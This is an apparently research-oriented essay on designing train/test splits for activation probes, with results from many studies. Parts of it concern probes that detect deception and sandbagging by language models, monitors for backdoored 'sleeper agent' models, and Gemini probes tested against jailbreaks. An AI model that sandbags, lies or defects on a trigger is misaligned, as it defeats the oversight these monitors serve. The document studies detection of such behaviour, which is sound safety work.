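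The choice of layer probably matters too. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a roleplaying probe on layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B. Its AUROC on sandbagging was 0.606, compared with 0.157 in the forum test for the same model at a shallower layer. The layer 15 probe also scored 0.706 on an insider-trading dataset where the model reported on its trades, and 0.874 on another where it had to confirm an earlier lie.

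Yoo and Skapars then asked whether the roleplaying data contained a direction that would transfer better. They took the 100 principal components of the training activations, the directions along which these vary most, and used labelled test data to choose 8 to 15 of them. Using just those components, a probe trained on roleplaying reached 0.832 on sandbagging and 0.929 on the insider-trading reports. The activations therefore contained a transferable signal that the ordinary probe had not found. Because this method needs labels from the new dataset, its scores don't show how a probe would do on unfamiliar data. When they instead chose components using a language model's descriptions of them, without test labels, the probe reached 0.662 and 0.881.

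Natarajan and colleagues tried the instructed-facts recipe on Gemma-2-9B and ten deception datasets. AUROC averaged 0.689. It was highest (0.984) on a game in which the model had to lie persuasively and lowest (0.374) on a test that pressures models to deny facts they know. When they instead trained a new probe on a random 80% of each dataset and tested it on the rest, AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. A researcher who used only random splits could have concluded that deception detection was nearly solved for this model.

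Across 2,000 probes, the choice of honest and dishonest prompts used in training accounted for 70.6% of the variance in performance, while the choice of facts accounted for 2.5%. Choosing the best prompt for each dataset raised average performance to 0.797, but Natarajan and colleagues used the test results to make that choice, so 0.797 is an upper limit for their set of prompts.

### When shared rules made no difference

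Having related rows in both the training and test sets doesn't always inflate the score. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) studied probes that judge whether a situation breaks a written rule, such as a limit on how long a company may keep personal data. They applied a difference-of-means probe on Llama-3.2-1B to cases from 20 regulatory domains. For 68% of the test cases, the training data included another case about the same source rule.

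Removing those test cases barely changed the average AUROC across the 19 domains where the comparison was possible. It was 0.956 on the full test sets and 0.962 on the cases with new rules. Eight domains had 30 or fewer cases left and all scored exactly 1.0, so the small rise isn't evidence that new rules are easier. In the fundamental rights domain, AUROC fell from 0.909 to 0.731, but only 31 cases remained.

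The overlap had so little effect because the probe hardly used the rule. When Sadhu and colleagues deleted the rule from every case and trained a new probe, AUROC rose by 0.003. Replacing the rule with one from another domain had the same effect. With only the rule and no description of the situation, AUROC was 0.563. Sharing rules between training and test therefore barely helped the probe predict the label, which fits Yuval and Rosset's result that the effect of overlap depends on how much the shared unit reveals.

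Success on new rules doesn't show that the probe can apply a rule. Sadhu and colleagues tested this with 200 sets of two rules and two situations. Each situation breaks one rule and complies with the other, and neither the rule nor the situation alone predicts the label. The original probe scored 0.50 to 0.54 on three models, and the best probe trained on these new cases reached 0.670. A language model that reasoned step by step scored 0.849 on a sample of the cases, so the task was solvable.

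Holding out whole datasets, or whole families of them, did lower the score. Sadhu and colleagues pooled 11 datasets about regulatory compliance, professional rules and general safety. The probe's average AUROC was 0.849 when it was trained and tested on separate examples from the same dataset, and 0.728 when it was trained only on the other ten. A classifier that only counted words also scored 0.728 on the held-out datasets. When they held out every dataset in a family, AUROC fell to about chance, at 0.55 for training on compliance and testing on safety and 0.48 for the reverse.

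## How is a grouped split set up, and how certain is its result?

For a random split, a researcher only has to decide what share of the rows to test on. A grouped split takes more decisions, and a mistake in any of them can let the leak back in. The steps are:

1. List everything that two rows can have in common, from single words to an original text that someone rewrote in several ways.
2. Choose the held-out unit, which is whatever would be new in the cases the claim is about.
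3. Assign whole groups to the training or test set, keeping the classes as balanced as the groups allow.
4. Count what the two sets still share, including exact and near duplicates.
5. Use only the training groups to fit the probe and to choose its scaling, layer, token position and threshold.

### Finding what rows share

A check for overlap between training and test data finds only the kinds of overlap that the researcher thinks to count. *KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes a classifier of patients' messages whose test held out whole families of rows. The training and evaluation data shared no families and no identical texts, but all 114,321 evaluation rows used a phrase from the training data.

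Similar wording is also an unreliable guide to which rows are related. A later version of the same data had 61 complaints that appeared both in a patient's words and in a carer's. For 60 of them, grouping by shared text put the patient's and carer's wordings in separate groups. Bayizere fixed this with the authoring records, which listed the phrases for each complaint. Probing datasets should therefore store each row's source text, template and entity from the start, because this information can be hard to recover later.

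Translations cause the same problem. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) avoids it by training separate probes on Chinese and English, so that a translation of a held-out scenario can't enter the training data.

### When two units cross

Suppose a claim is about new cities in new templates, and every city appears equally often in two templates. Holding out 20% of the cities and one template divides the rows like this:

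| | Training template | Held-out template |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of cities | 40% of rows, for training | 40%, unused |
| 20% of cities | 10%, unused | 10%, for testing |

In general, holding out a share p of the cities and q of the templates leaves (1 − p)(1 − q) of the rows for training and pq for testing. Here half the rows go unused, just as many word pairs go unused when both words must be new. The researcher can repeat the test, holding out each combination of one fifth of the cities and one template. These ten rounds test every row exactly once, but each probe trains on only 40% of the rows.

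The unused rows can serve as extra test sets. Scoring the same probe on new cities in the training template, and on training cities in the new template, helps show whether the city or the template causes a drop in score. The amount of training data can't explain a difference between these two scores, because both come from the same probe.

Merging groups avoids discarding rows. Rows that share either unit go into the same group, as do rows connected through a chain of such links. This works if few rows are connected. In the example, every city appears in both templates, so all the rows would end up in one group and no split would be possible.

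Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, trained classifiers to detect when a model invents catalogue codes for cyberattack techniques or software weaknesses. Their main split kept all answers to a prompt together, but the same code could appear in both training and test answers. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a classifier that used only the codes had an AUROC of 0.98. They tried other groupings, including one that combined prompts and invented codes, but concluded that their data could not support an estimate of performance on unseen codes.

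### Choosing the layer without the test groups

Grouping prevents only some kinds of leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types, four of which come from failing to separate the training and test data: having no test set, preprocessing both sets together, using test rows to select features, and leaving duplicates in both sets. Choosing a probe's layer by its test score is a form of feature selection, and when there are 32 layers to choose from, the best score is partly due to luck.

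Nested cross-validation solves this with one loop inside another. For the dataset with 300 cities, Spanish words and companies, it could work like this:

1. Set aside 60 subjects for testing.
2. Divide the other 240 into three groups of 80. For each layer, train on two groups and score the third, until each group has been the third one once.
3. Choose the layer with the best average score, and train a new probe at that layer on all 240 subjects.
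4. Score that probe on the 60 test subjects.
5. Repeat with each of the other fifths as the test set.

With 32 layers, this takes 5 × (3 × 32 + 1) = 485 probes. That is practical for linear probes because the language model needs to produce the activations only once. The final score describes the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, which may differ between rounds.

The inner loop must keep groups together too. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) warn in *Model validation in machine learning* that it can otherwise favour settings that exploit recognition of a subject. The outer score still measures the chosen probe fairly, but the probe may be badly chosen. Yen's separated pairs made layer scores misleading in a similar way. In a leave-one-dataset-out test, the inner loop should therefore hold out whole datasets as well.

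The size of the bias varies. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which probes models of brain signals, compares choosing the layer on test data with choosing it on separate validation data in 36 cases. Choosing on test data raised the best reported score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in one case. In nine cases, an intermediate layer seemed to beat the model's output only because the layer was chosen on test data.

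The bias was much smaller, at 0.001 to 0.019, in *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), which compared twelve layers and split the words into three groups. For each test group, the study chose the layer with the best accuracy on the other two. This method needs less computation than full nesting because it reuses the same probes, but it is less strict because the probes evaluated on those two groups had trained on words from the test group.

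Researchers can also avoid the inner loop by fixing the layer in advance. Li and colleagues always used the layer 70% of the way through the model. If the final test uses separate datasets, ordinary grouped cross-validation on the training data is enough to choose the layer. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this method and keeps matched pairs together.

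*Excess Separability* (2026) sets the threshold at the median of the held-out scores, which requires no test labels. This method suits a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative rows, but not a monitor that must judge a single new prompt.

### Comparing two splits fairly

A grouped split can lower a score just because it leaves less training data. In the example with crossing units, the probe trains on 40% of the rows, while an ordinary random split might give it 80%. To compare the two splits, the researcher should cut the random training set to match the grouped one in size and class balance, as Waldis and colleagues did for their topic splits.

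Training sets of the same size can still differ in variety. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* used 20% of the positions in a stretch of text for training, whether it chose them at random or took them all from the beginning. For the slowly changing process where R² fell from 0.88 to 0.64, a third test on entirely new sequences gave 0.74, so the probe did better on new sequences than on a later part of the sequence it had trained on. Perhaps the beginning of a slow sequence contains too few of the process's possible states to train a good probe. If so, part of the drop to 0.64 came from less varied training data rather than from removing the leak.

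Using a single probe can make the comparison cleaner. The researcher trains it on most of the rows about 240 subjects, then tests it on the remaining rows about those subjects and on the rows about the 60 new subjects. But if the labels are balanced within each subject, the score on the remaining rows can be too low, as with the statements about India.

Class balance in the test data affects some measures more than others. Baygin and colleagues give an example of a classifier that catches 68% of positive cases and wrongly flags 4% of negative ones. If half the cases are positive, its F1 score is 79.1%. If only 5% are positive, F1 falls to 55.7%, because false alarms make up more of the flagged cases. AUROC is 0.934 at both class balances. A difference in F1 between two splits may therefore come only from their different class balances. The scikit-learn tool StratifiedGroupKFold keeps groups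 whole while keeping class proportions as similar across folds as it can.

### Groups are the sample

Rows from the same group tend to be right or wrong together, so each extra row adds less information than a row from a new group. Suppose there are n rows in groups of m, and the correlation between the errors of two rows in a group is ρ. For estimating average accuracy, they are worth about as much as this many independent rows:

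n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, the 1,200 rows about 300 subjects are equivalent to 480 independent rows. Larger groups reduce the equivalent number much further. One of Bayizere's evaluation sets had 17,942 rows made from nine sentences, and with the same correlation it would be equivalent to only about 18 independent rows.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a rate measured on 670 responses to 52 prompts and bases its confidence interval on the 52 prompts. For a rate near 50%, this gives a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, compared with about 4 if the interval were based on the 670 responses.

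The difference is larger still when the groups are whole datasets. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained five kinds of probe on Llama-3.1-8B to detect malicious prompts, using 168,440 prompts from 29 datasets. When they held out one dataset at a time, the standard deviation of accuracy across datasets was 0.25 to 0.30, depending on the probe. They contrast this with 0.01 across random folds, but the random-fold result they report is an AUROC of 99.80% ± 0.01%, so the contrast may be even greater on the same scale.

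The linear probe correctly classified every prompt in one set of malicious tool instructions, but only 0.4% of a set of harmless conversations involving tools. Some of this spread comes from the fixed threshold of 0.5. Of the 29 datasets, 22 contain only one class, so a general shift in scores can move their accuracy almost anywhere between 0 and 100%.

If the scores of G groups have a standard deviation of s, the standard error of their average is roughly s/√G. With s = 0.25, that is about 0.10 for six groups and 0.05 for 29, which gives 95% intervals of about ±0.26 and ±0.10. These figures are approximate because the probes share training data. Any two of the 29 probes have 27 of their 28 training datasets in common. Treating all 168,440 prompts as independent would give a standard error of only 0.001.

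A bootstrap that resamples groups also works for measures other than averages. The researcher draws G groups at random with replacement, keeps all the rows of each, and recalculates the score. If a group is drawn twice, its rows count twice. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. Researchers usually don't retrain the probes for each draw, so the interval leaves out the variation that would come from training on different groups.

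A researcher comparing two probes should use the same resampled groups for both. *Masked complex non-decimated wavelet features for patient-level classification of contrast-enhanced mammography* (2026) explains that variation caused by which patients enter a resample then cancels out in the difference between their scores.

David and colleagues' results show why this comparison is useful. Their MultiMax probe, which picks out the highest-scoring tokens in a prompt, had an overall accuracy of 82.1%, compared with 77.5% for the linear probe. But the average difference across the 29 datasets was only 2.7 points, with a standard error of about 5.3 points. MultiMax was 93 points better on one dataset and 93 points worse on another. The results therefore don't show that MultiMax would do better on a new dataset.

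No resampling method can make up for having very few groups. Five groups allow only 126 different resamples, and *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) cautions that a narrow interval from five datasets is not evidence of a large effective sample. In such cases, Baygin and colleagues recommend reporting the result for each group. Likewise, the example with two templates is still a sample of two templates, however many cities it covers.

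### Different data for training, validation and testing

Google DeepMind used different kinds of data at each stage when it developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks on its Gemini models. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the design:

| Kind of data | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests | From one Google product | From another product, without coding | From that other product, coding only |
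| Short attack requests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmless security questions | Yes | No | Yes |
| Conversations with several turns | Yes | No | Yes |
| Very long prompts | No | No | Yes |
| Jailbreaks and automated attacks | No | No | Yes |

No prompt appears in more than one of the three sets. The team also checked for overlap between long and short prompts, and removed 1,711 of the 2,147 long attack prompts because they matched short requests in the training data. This left 436.

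They chose the threshold on the validation data, weighting false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as missed attacks. They also trained each kind of probe from 100 random starting points and kept the one with the lowest validation error. For one kind of probe, the version they kept had a test error of 0.045, while the lowest test error among the 100 was 0.022. Choosing by test error would have roughly halved the reported error without making the probe any better on new data.

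The separation was weaker for probes designed by AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's automated system for improving code. The feedback that guided its search included some long prompts, a kind of data otherwise reserved for testing. Kramár and colleagues doubt that this made much difference, because the designs also worked well on another model and other tasks.

The team's error bars for probes show how much the result might change with a different set of 100 starting points. The error bars for language models that classify prompts directly are calculated as if every test row were independent. But the team created the jailbreak test data by applying a list of jailbreaks to a much smaller set of attack requests, so many rows are versions of the same request, and neither kind of error bar measures uncertainty across groups.

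## Which split does a claim about a concept need?

A researcher who writes that a model "represents" a concept may mean only that a probe can predict the label on similar data, or may mean that the model relies on the concept when it answers. Each claim has its own rival explanation for a high probe score. A split is useful if the claim and its rival predict different results on it. If no split can distinguish the two, the researcher needs another kind of control. The table lists seven common claims, roughly from weakest to strongest.

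| Claim | Rival explanation | What to hold out | Control to add | What a pass supports | What a failure supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A probe can decode the property on this kind of data | Luck, duplicates, or a layer chosen on test data | Rows, or whole groups if new data will bring new ones | Shuffled labels; layer chosen on training data | The probe will do about as well on more data of the same kind | This kind of probe can't read the property from this much data |
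| Each word carries the property | The probe recognizes words and supplies memorized labels | Word types | A random label for each word | Words with the property share a feature that new words have too | The activation may identify the word without marking the property |
| The network works out the property from context | The word alone gives away its usual label | Sentences, using words that occur with both labels | A probe on static embeddings; an untrained network | The activation adds information that the word lacks | Context adds little that this probe can read |
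| The model represents the property whatever the wording | The probe reads a feature of one template | Templates | Every template in every class; a second probe trained on the new wording | The direction works for the wordings tested | This direction depends on the wording |
| The model represents the property across topics | Topic predicts the label, or each topic has its own direction | Several topics in turn | Balanced labels within each topic; several training topics | The direction works on new topics of a similar kind | The probe found no general direction, though one may exist |
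| A monitor will work on new traffic | The probe detects source, vocabulary or format | Source datasets and their close relatives; later data | A word-count baseline; cue removal; a threshold fixed in advance | Similar performance on traffic that resembles the held-out sources | The monitor isn't ready, but the model may still represent the property |
| The model uses the property | Later layers ignore it | Whatever the scope of the claim requires | An intervention, compared with random directions | Changing this direction changes the behaviour tested | This direction has no clear effect, but another might |

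The order is only rough, because a monitor can work even if the model never uses the feature that the probe reads, and a model can use a feature that exists for one topic only. Barez and colleagues describe a monitor of this kind, which MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 for "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. The monitor's direction was the difference between average activations for "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. It detected triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99, although the data used to compute the direction contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggested that triggered and normal activations were so far apart that many directions would have separated them. If so, the separation helps a monitor of those models but makes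 the result weak evidence that this direction represents danger.

### Words and contexts

The claims about words and context are easy to confuse because researchers often use new words to test both. Testing on new words rules out memorized labels, but it doesn't show that the network used the context, because a new word can resemble known words with the same label. For instance, Levy and colleagues' classifiers recognized new category words from static vectors alone.

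Words that take both labels make a better test of context. "Love", for example, can be a noun or a verb. If each test word occurs equally often as both, a probe that uses only the word's identity scores 50%, whether or not the word appeared in training. Any accuracy above 50% must come from the rest of the sentence. The researcher should still hold out whole passages, so that the probe isn't tested on sentences whose neighbours were in the training set.

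Ambiguous words are a minority and may be unusual, so a score on this test can't be assumed to hold for the whole vocabulary. The test works well alongside conditional probing, which compares the activation with the static embedding on all words. Conditional probing covers more of the language but gives a less direct answer.

### When a stricter split is not better

Holding out more than a claim requires can make a true claim look false. Suppose a company wants to know whether activations reveal which of its 500 products a customer is writing about. Every future message will mention one of the same 500, so the test set should contain new messages about those products. Holding out some products would test whether the probe generalizes to new ones, which isn't part of the claim. Similarly, a claim about a fixed vocabulary can be tested without holding out words, even if the probe succeeds by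 recognizing each word.

Even when the stricter split matches the claim, the probe may fail because its training data were too narrow. This may have happened in the hypernymy test on BERT, which used nine broader terms.

*Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation* (2023) includes a check for this problem in hate speech classifiers. The researchers set aside 10% of the data as an independent test set, then built a deliberately difficult split from the rest. Models trained on the difficult split did badly on its test part, but on the independent data they did about as well as models trained and tested on random splits. The training part therefore contained enough information to learn the task in general.

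The check is easy to copy for probes, but a probe can pass it while doing poorly on difficult cases. Suppose difficult cases make up 10% of all data, and a probe is right on 80% of ordinary cases and 50% of difficult ones. Its accuracy on an independent random sample is 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 50 = 77%, which looks good even though the training data might lack the examples needed for the difficult cases. To find out, the researcher can add a few difficult cases to the training set and see how quickly accuracy on such cases improves. Fast improvement suggests that the activations contain the property and that the original training data lacked the examples needed to find it.

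### What no split can rule out

If a shortcut matches the label in every row, no split will reveal it. For example, every true statement in the dataset might end with a full stop, and no false statement might. More often, a shortcut matches the label in most rows. If it matches in 95% of the rows of every group, a probe that uses only the shortcut scores about 95% under every split. Because the score doesn't drop from a random split to a topic split, a researcher may take this as proof that the probe has found a general concept. But a stable score only rules out shortcuts that differ between groups.

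Three controls can help, each with its own weakness:

- Matched examples supply rows in which the shortcut and the property disagree. The researcher must already suspect the shortcut in order to write them.
- A text-only baseline, such as a classifier that counts words, shows how well someone could predict the label without the model. If it scores as high as the probe on the same held-out groups, the probe's score is no evidence of anything beyond the words. It doesn't prove that the probe relies on the words.
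- Cue removal deletes the suspected giveaway and tests the probe again. The deletion can also change the property, or make the text so odd that any probe would fail.

A dataset may already contain some matched examples. If the shortcut holds in 95% of 240 test rows, it fails in 12. A probe that detects the property gets most of those 12 right, while one that relies on the shortcut gets them all wrong. Reporting accuracy on these rows separately requires no new data, although 12 rows give only a rough estimate.

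Researchers can also search for shortcuts they haven't thought of. *Learning to Split for Automatic Bias Detection* (2022) trains two networks against each other, a Splitter and a Predictor. The Splitter assigns rows to training or test, the Predictor learns from the training rows, and the Splitter then changes the assignment to make the Predictor do worse on the test rows. The label proportions stay similar on both sides, so the Splitter can't succeed by putting all of one class in the test set.

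On MNLI, a dataset in which a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, the method put most inputs that had negation words and the label "contradiction" into the training set. In the test set, most inputs with negation words had one of the other two labels. A researcher can inspect such a split and see the shortcut, which here is to predict "contradiction" when a negation word appears. The same search could work on a probe's dataset, but it can't find a shortcut that holds throughout the dataset, because it needs rows where the shortcut fails. Since the search looks for the worst split, the resulting score also isn't an estimate of performance on new data.

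### Why a claim about use needs an intervention

A split changes which inputs the probe sees. A claim about use concerns what later layers do with the activation, which is the same whatever the split. Suppose an activation contains a property y along direction v and another feature z along direction u, at right angles to v:

h = y·v + z·u

If the later layers read only u, the property has no effect on the output, but a probe that reads v still has perfect accuracy on every word, template and topic.

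Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that something like this happens in trained networks. They used MNLI as the main task and trained small networks on a subset in which every sentence's main verb was in the past tense. Since tense never varied, it couldn't help these networks choose an answer. For comparison, they trained other networks on equally many examples with mixed tenses. They then froze both sets of networks and trained probes to predict tense, with different target words in training and test so that the probe couldn't memorize them. They repeated the experiment for the number (singular or plural) of the subject and the object. For one of the networks, the probes' accuracies were:

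| Property | Network trained on varied data | Network trained with the property held constant | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% | 50% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% | 50% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% | 50% |

Much of this information came from the word embeddings, which had been trained on other text. When the networks started from random embeddings, accuracy on tense fell to about 63%, but it was again nearly the same whether or not tense had varied in training.

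Ravichander and colleagues designed an artificial task so that they knew what information the network needed. The network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, a or b. In half of the strings, they inserted the letter c at a random later position, where it didn't affect the answer. A probe still predicted whether a string contained a c with accuracy well above chance. Smaller networks kept less of this information, which suggests that networks with spare capacity retain details they don't need. These were small recurrent and word-averaging networks, not transformers, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the architecture.

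Recent studies intervene on the activations directly. One method removes what the probe reads. With probe weights w, it replaces each activation h by

h′ = h − (h·w / |w|²) w

and measures how the model's behaviour changes. Another method copies the part of the activation along w from one input to another and checks whether the output changes to match. Both need a comparison with random directions, since any large enough change can disturb a model.

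*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compares two models, Chameleon-7B and BAGEL. Probes were at least 0.999 accurate at every layer of both, so a researcher could not have used their scores to predict that the models would respond differently to interventions. Intervening along a single direction had a selective effect of 33.2 percentage points in Chameleon-7B. In BAGEL, the effect was −7.3 points, which was within the range of chance, and intervening on 16 directions at once did no better than controls.

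A probe can also read the right property along the wrong direction. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that many probes can reach the same accuracy with different directions, so accuracy can't identify the one that the model uses. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) gives a reason why an ordinary probe may choose badly. Take the directions along which activations vary independently. If the activations have variance V along one of them and covariance C with the target, the probe's weight there is

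- C / V for ordinary least squares
- C / (V + λ) for ridge regression, which penalizes large weights by an amount λ.

Suppose the model uses a direction with V = 100 and C = 9, and an idle direction has V = 0.0001 and C = 0.001. Least squares gives them weights of 0.09 and 10, so the probe points almost entirely along the idle direction. Ridge regression with λ = 1 gives weights of 0.089 and 0.001. Both probes predict the target well, because the idle direction varies so little that even a weight of 10 hardly affects the score.

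In the experiments, least-squares probes decoded the target but mostly failed when used for intervention, while ridge probes largely worked. On a toy transformer, the failure persisted even when the data covered every possible input, so sampling noise can't be the cause and there are no unseen inputs to hold out. The researchers used intervention results to select the ridge probes, though, so choosing the ridge penalty λ by test accuracy might not work as well.

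Only some of the features a probe reads may be relevant. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) breaks activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, then ranks the features by how closely they align with the probe and by how strongly the model's output responds to them. Removing features that ranked high on both measures flipped the output much more often than removing the same number of random features or features that mattered only to the probe.

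A failed intervention doesn't prove that the model ignores the property. Barez and colleagues note that the model may store a redundant copy of it elsewhere, and that removing a concept can leave traces of it or damage other concepts. They also warn that a direction may steer a model on one kind of data but not on another. Interventions therefore need held-out groups too. To show that a model uses the property across topics, a researcher should find the direction on some topics and intervene on others.

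### Is there a right split?

Researchers in language processing have argued about which splits to use since at least 2019, though mostly for whole systems rather than probes. Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We need to talk about standard splits*, objected to comparing systems on one fixed split. If a field publishes whatever scores best on the same test set for two decades, some of the apparent progress will be adaptation to that test set. A single split also can't show whether the systems would rank the same way on another.

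In "We Need to Talk about Standard Splits", Gorman and Bedrick retrained six part-of-speech taggers and reproduced their published ranking on the standard split of a newspaper corpus. Most of the ranking also held on twenty random splits, but the Stanford tagger was significantly better than its rival LAPOS on only one of them, and worse on two. When they used a re-annotated version of the corpus, the Stanford tagger was worse on fourteen splits. They recommended random splits for comparing systems.

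Scores were also slightly higher on the random splits, and Gorman and Bedrick gave a likely reason. In the standard split, "asbestos" occurs fifteen times in one training document and once in the test set. Shuffling sentences would put parts of that document in both the training and test sets. Random splitting, their remedy for overfitting, therefore introduced the kind of leakage that grouped splits prevent.

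Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, replied that users care about performance on data nobody has collected yet. They tested seven tasks on new samples from similar sources, such as another newspaper or a later year, and found that random splits overestimated performance on all seven. They also tried adversarial splits, which make the training and test data as different as possible. These gave closer estimates on average, but still overestimated performance on four tasks and underestimated it on three.

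Two of the tasks used probes on BERT. One was to detect whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. The probe avoided 81% of a random guesser's errors with random splits, 71% with adversarial splits and 45% on new books. If half the sentences had swapped words, its accuracies were about 90%, 85% and 73%. The new books came from Project Gutenberg, which holds mostly older works, so differences in language may explain part of the drop.

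Random splits could also mislead researchers about how systems rank. Removing one component from a tagger lowered its score from 0.962 to 0.952 on random splits but raised it from 0.927 to 0.930 on the new sample. This is the best evidence against Gorman and Bedrick's proposal, because they recommended random splits for ranking systems. Søgaard and colleagues would prefer several independent test sets, or adversarial splits when those aren't available.

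Szymański and Gorman (2020) defended random splits in *Is the Best Better?*. They repeated cross-validation twenty times on two datasets and estimated the probability that one tagger would beat another on a new dataset. They estimated an 82% chance that the Stanford and LAPOS taggers were practically equivalent in accuracy per word. But they stated that such estimates are valid only if the datasets are a representative sample, which Søgaard and colleagues doubted.

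*What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) makes the strongest case against adversarial tests, which are built by collecting examples on which current models fail. Such a benchmark guarantees low scores without showing which ability is missing, and it can leave out skills that the models already have. In the extreme case, a model would score zero on a test set made only of its own errors. The same objection applies to an adversarial split of a probe's data, where a low score may reflect the search for a hard split more than it reflects the model. Bowman and Dahl preferred ordinary test sets, but only if the data cover the full range of the task and contain no artifacts that allow a high score without the ability being tested.

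Liu and Dorr (2024), in *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability*, compared both kinds of split on the task of dividing words into meaningful parts in 19 languages. They set aside "new" data either at random or adversarially, then split the rest in both ways. Averaged over their four models, the F1 scores were roughly:

| New data | Split of the remaining data | Score on the split's own test set | Score on the new data |
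|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Random | Adversarial | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Adversarial | Random | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Adversarial | Adversarial | 0.55 | 0.47 |

Each split gave the better estimate when it imitated the way the new data differed from the old. Liu and Dorr favoured random splits overall, partly because these splits ranked the models slightly more consistently and partly because models trained on them scored higher on new data. The higher scores are relevant to how to train a model, not how to estimate its performance. All the new data also came from the original datasets, so the study doesn't show which split gives better estimates for data from new sources.

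The two sides of the debate are partly answering different questions. Repeated splits show whether a ranking, for example of layers, depends on which rows happened to be in the test set. They can't show how a probe will do on data unlike any in the collection, and independent test sets are the best evidence for that. A researcher can do both, using repeated grouped splits to compare probes and a fresh dataset to test the chosen one. The fresh dataset loses its value if the researcher keeps reusing it. *We Need to Talk About train-dev-test Splits* (van der Goot, 2021) raised this problem and proposed a separate set for tuning.

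### "This model has a linear representation of truth"

The 1,200 rows about cities, Spanish words and companies can test several versions of this claim. Each of the 300 subjects has two true and two false rows, and half of the rows are negated.

| Test | Training rows | Test rows | What a high score supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New subjects | 960 | 240 | A linear probe can read truth for new subjects in these six frames |
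| New subjects; train on affirmed rows, test on negated ones | 480 | 120 | The same direction works when "not" is added |
| New topic | 800 | 400 | The direction works on a topic missing from training |
| New topic; train on affirmed rows, test on negated ones | 400 | 200 | The direction survives both changes at once |

Even the weakest version needs a split by subject, because a random split could make the score too low, as with the statements about India. The subject split has 240 test rows but only 60 subjects. If errors within a subject have a correlation of 0.5, the 240 rows are equivalent to about 96 independent rows, so an accuracy of 90% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points.

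If the probe then fails on negated rows, the researcher can train on both affirmed and negated rows. A high score would then show that one direction fits both forms, but not that the probe works on new wording, because both forms were in training. Testing new wording would require a third form held out of training, such as "It is false that the city of Lyon is in Japan".

The topic test has only three rounds, and they aren't equally hard. Cities and companies share country names, while Spanish words share neither the names nor the type of fact. A paper should therefore report the three scores separately. A probe that passes on cities and companies but fails on Spanish words may have found a direction for facts about places, or it may have trained on too few topics to isolate a general direction, as in the XOR example.

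Even if the probe passes all four tests, it may be detecting something other than truth that no split of these rows can rule out. Every statement pairs a subject with an answer, and it is true when the pair matches and "not" is absent, or when the pair doesn't match and "not" is present. A feature that combines matching with negation is therefore identical to truth in all 1,200 rows. So is a feature for what most people would accept, since the facts are uncontroversial. A word-count baseline won't detect either problem. It would score about 50% on new subjects, because each word is as common in true statements as in false ones.

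Separating these explanations requires testing the probe on other kinds of statements. Popular misconceptions, such as the belief that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, are false but widely repeated. If the probe labels them as true, "widely accepted" describes its direction better than "true". Counting statements, like those about lists of cities in Poulis and colleagues' work, are also useful because their truth depends on more than a single matching pair.

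The word "has" may also imply that the model uses the direction. To test that, the researcher could find w on two topics, then ask the model whether statements from the third are true while shifting its activations along w. The answers should change much more than they do with random shifts of the same size, and the model should still be able to name the city or company in the statement. If the answers don't change, the researcher can still report that a linear probe can classify statements about new subjects and topics as true or false from the activations, but has no evidence that the model uses that direction to answer.
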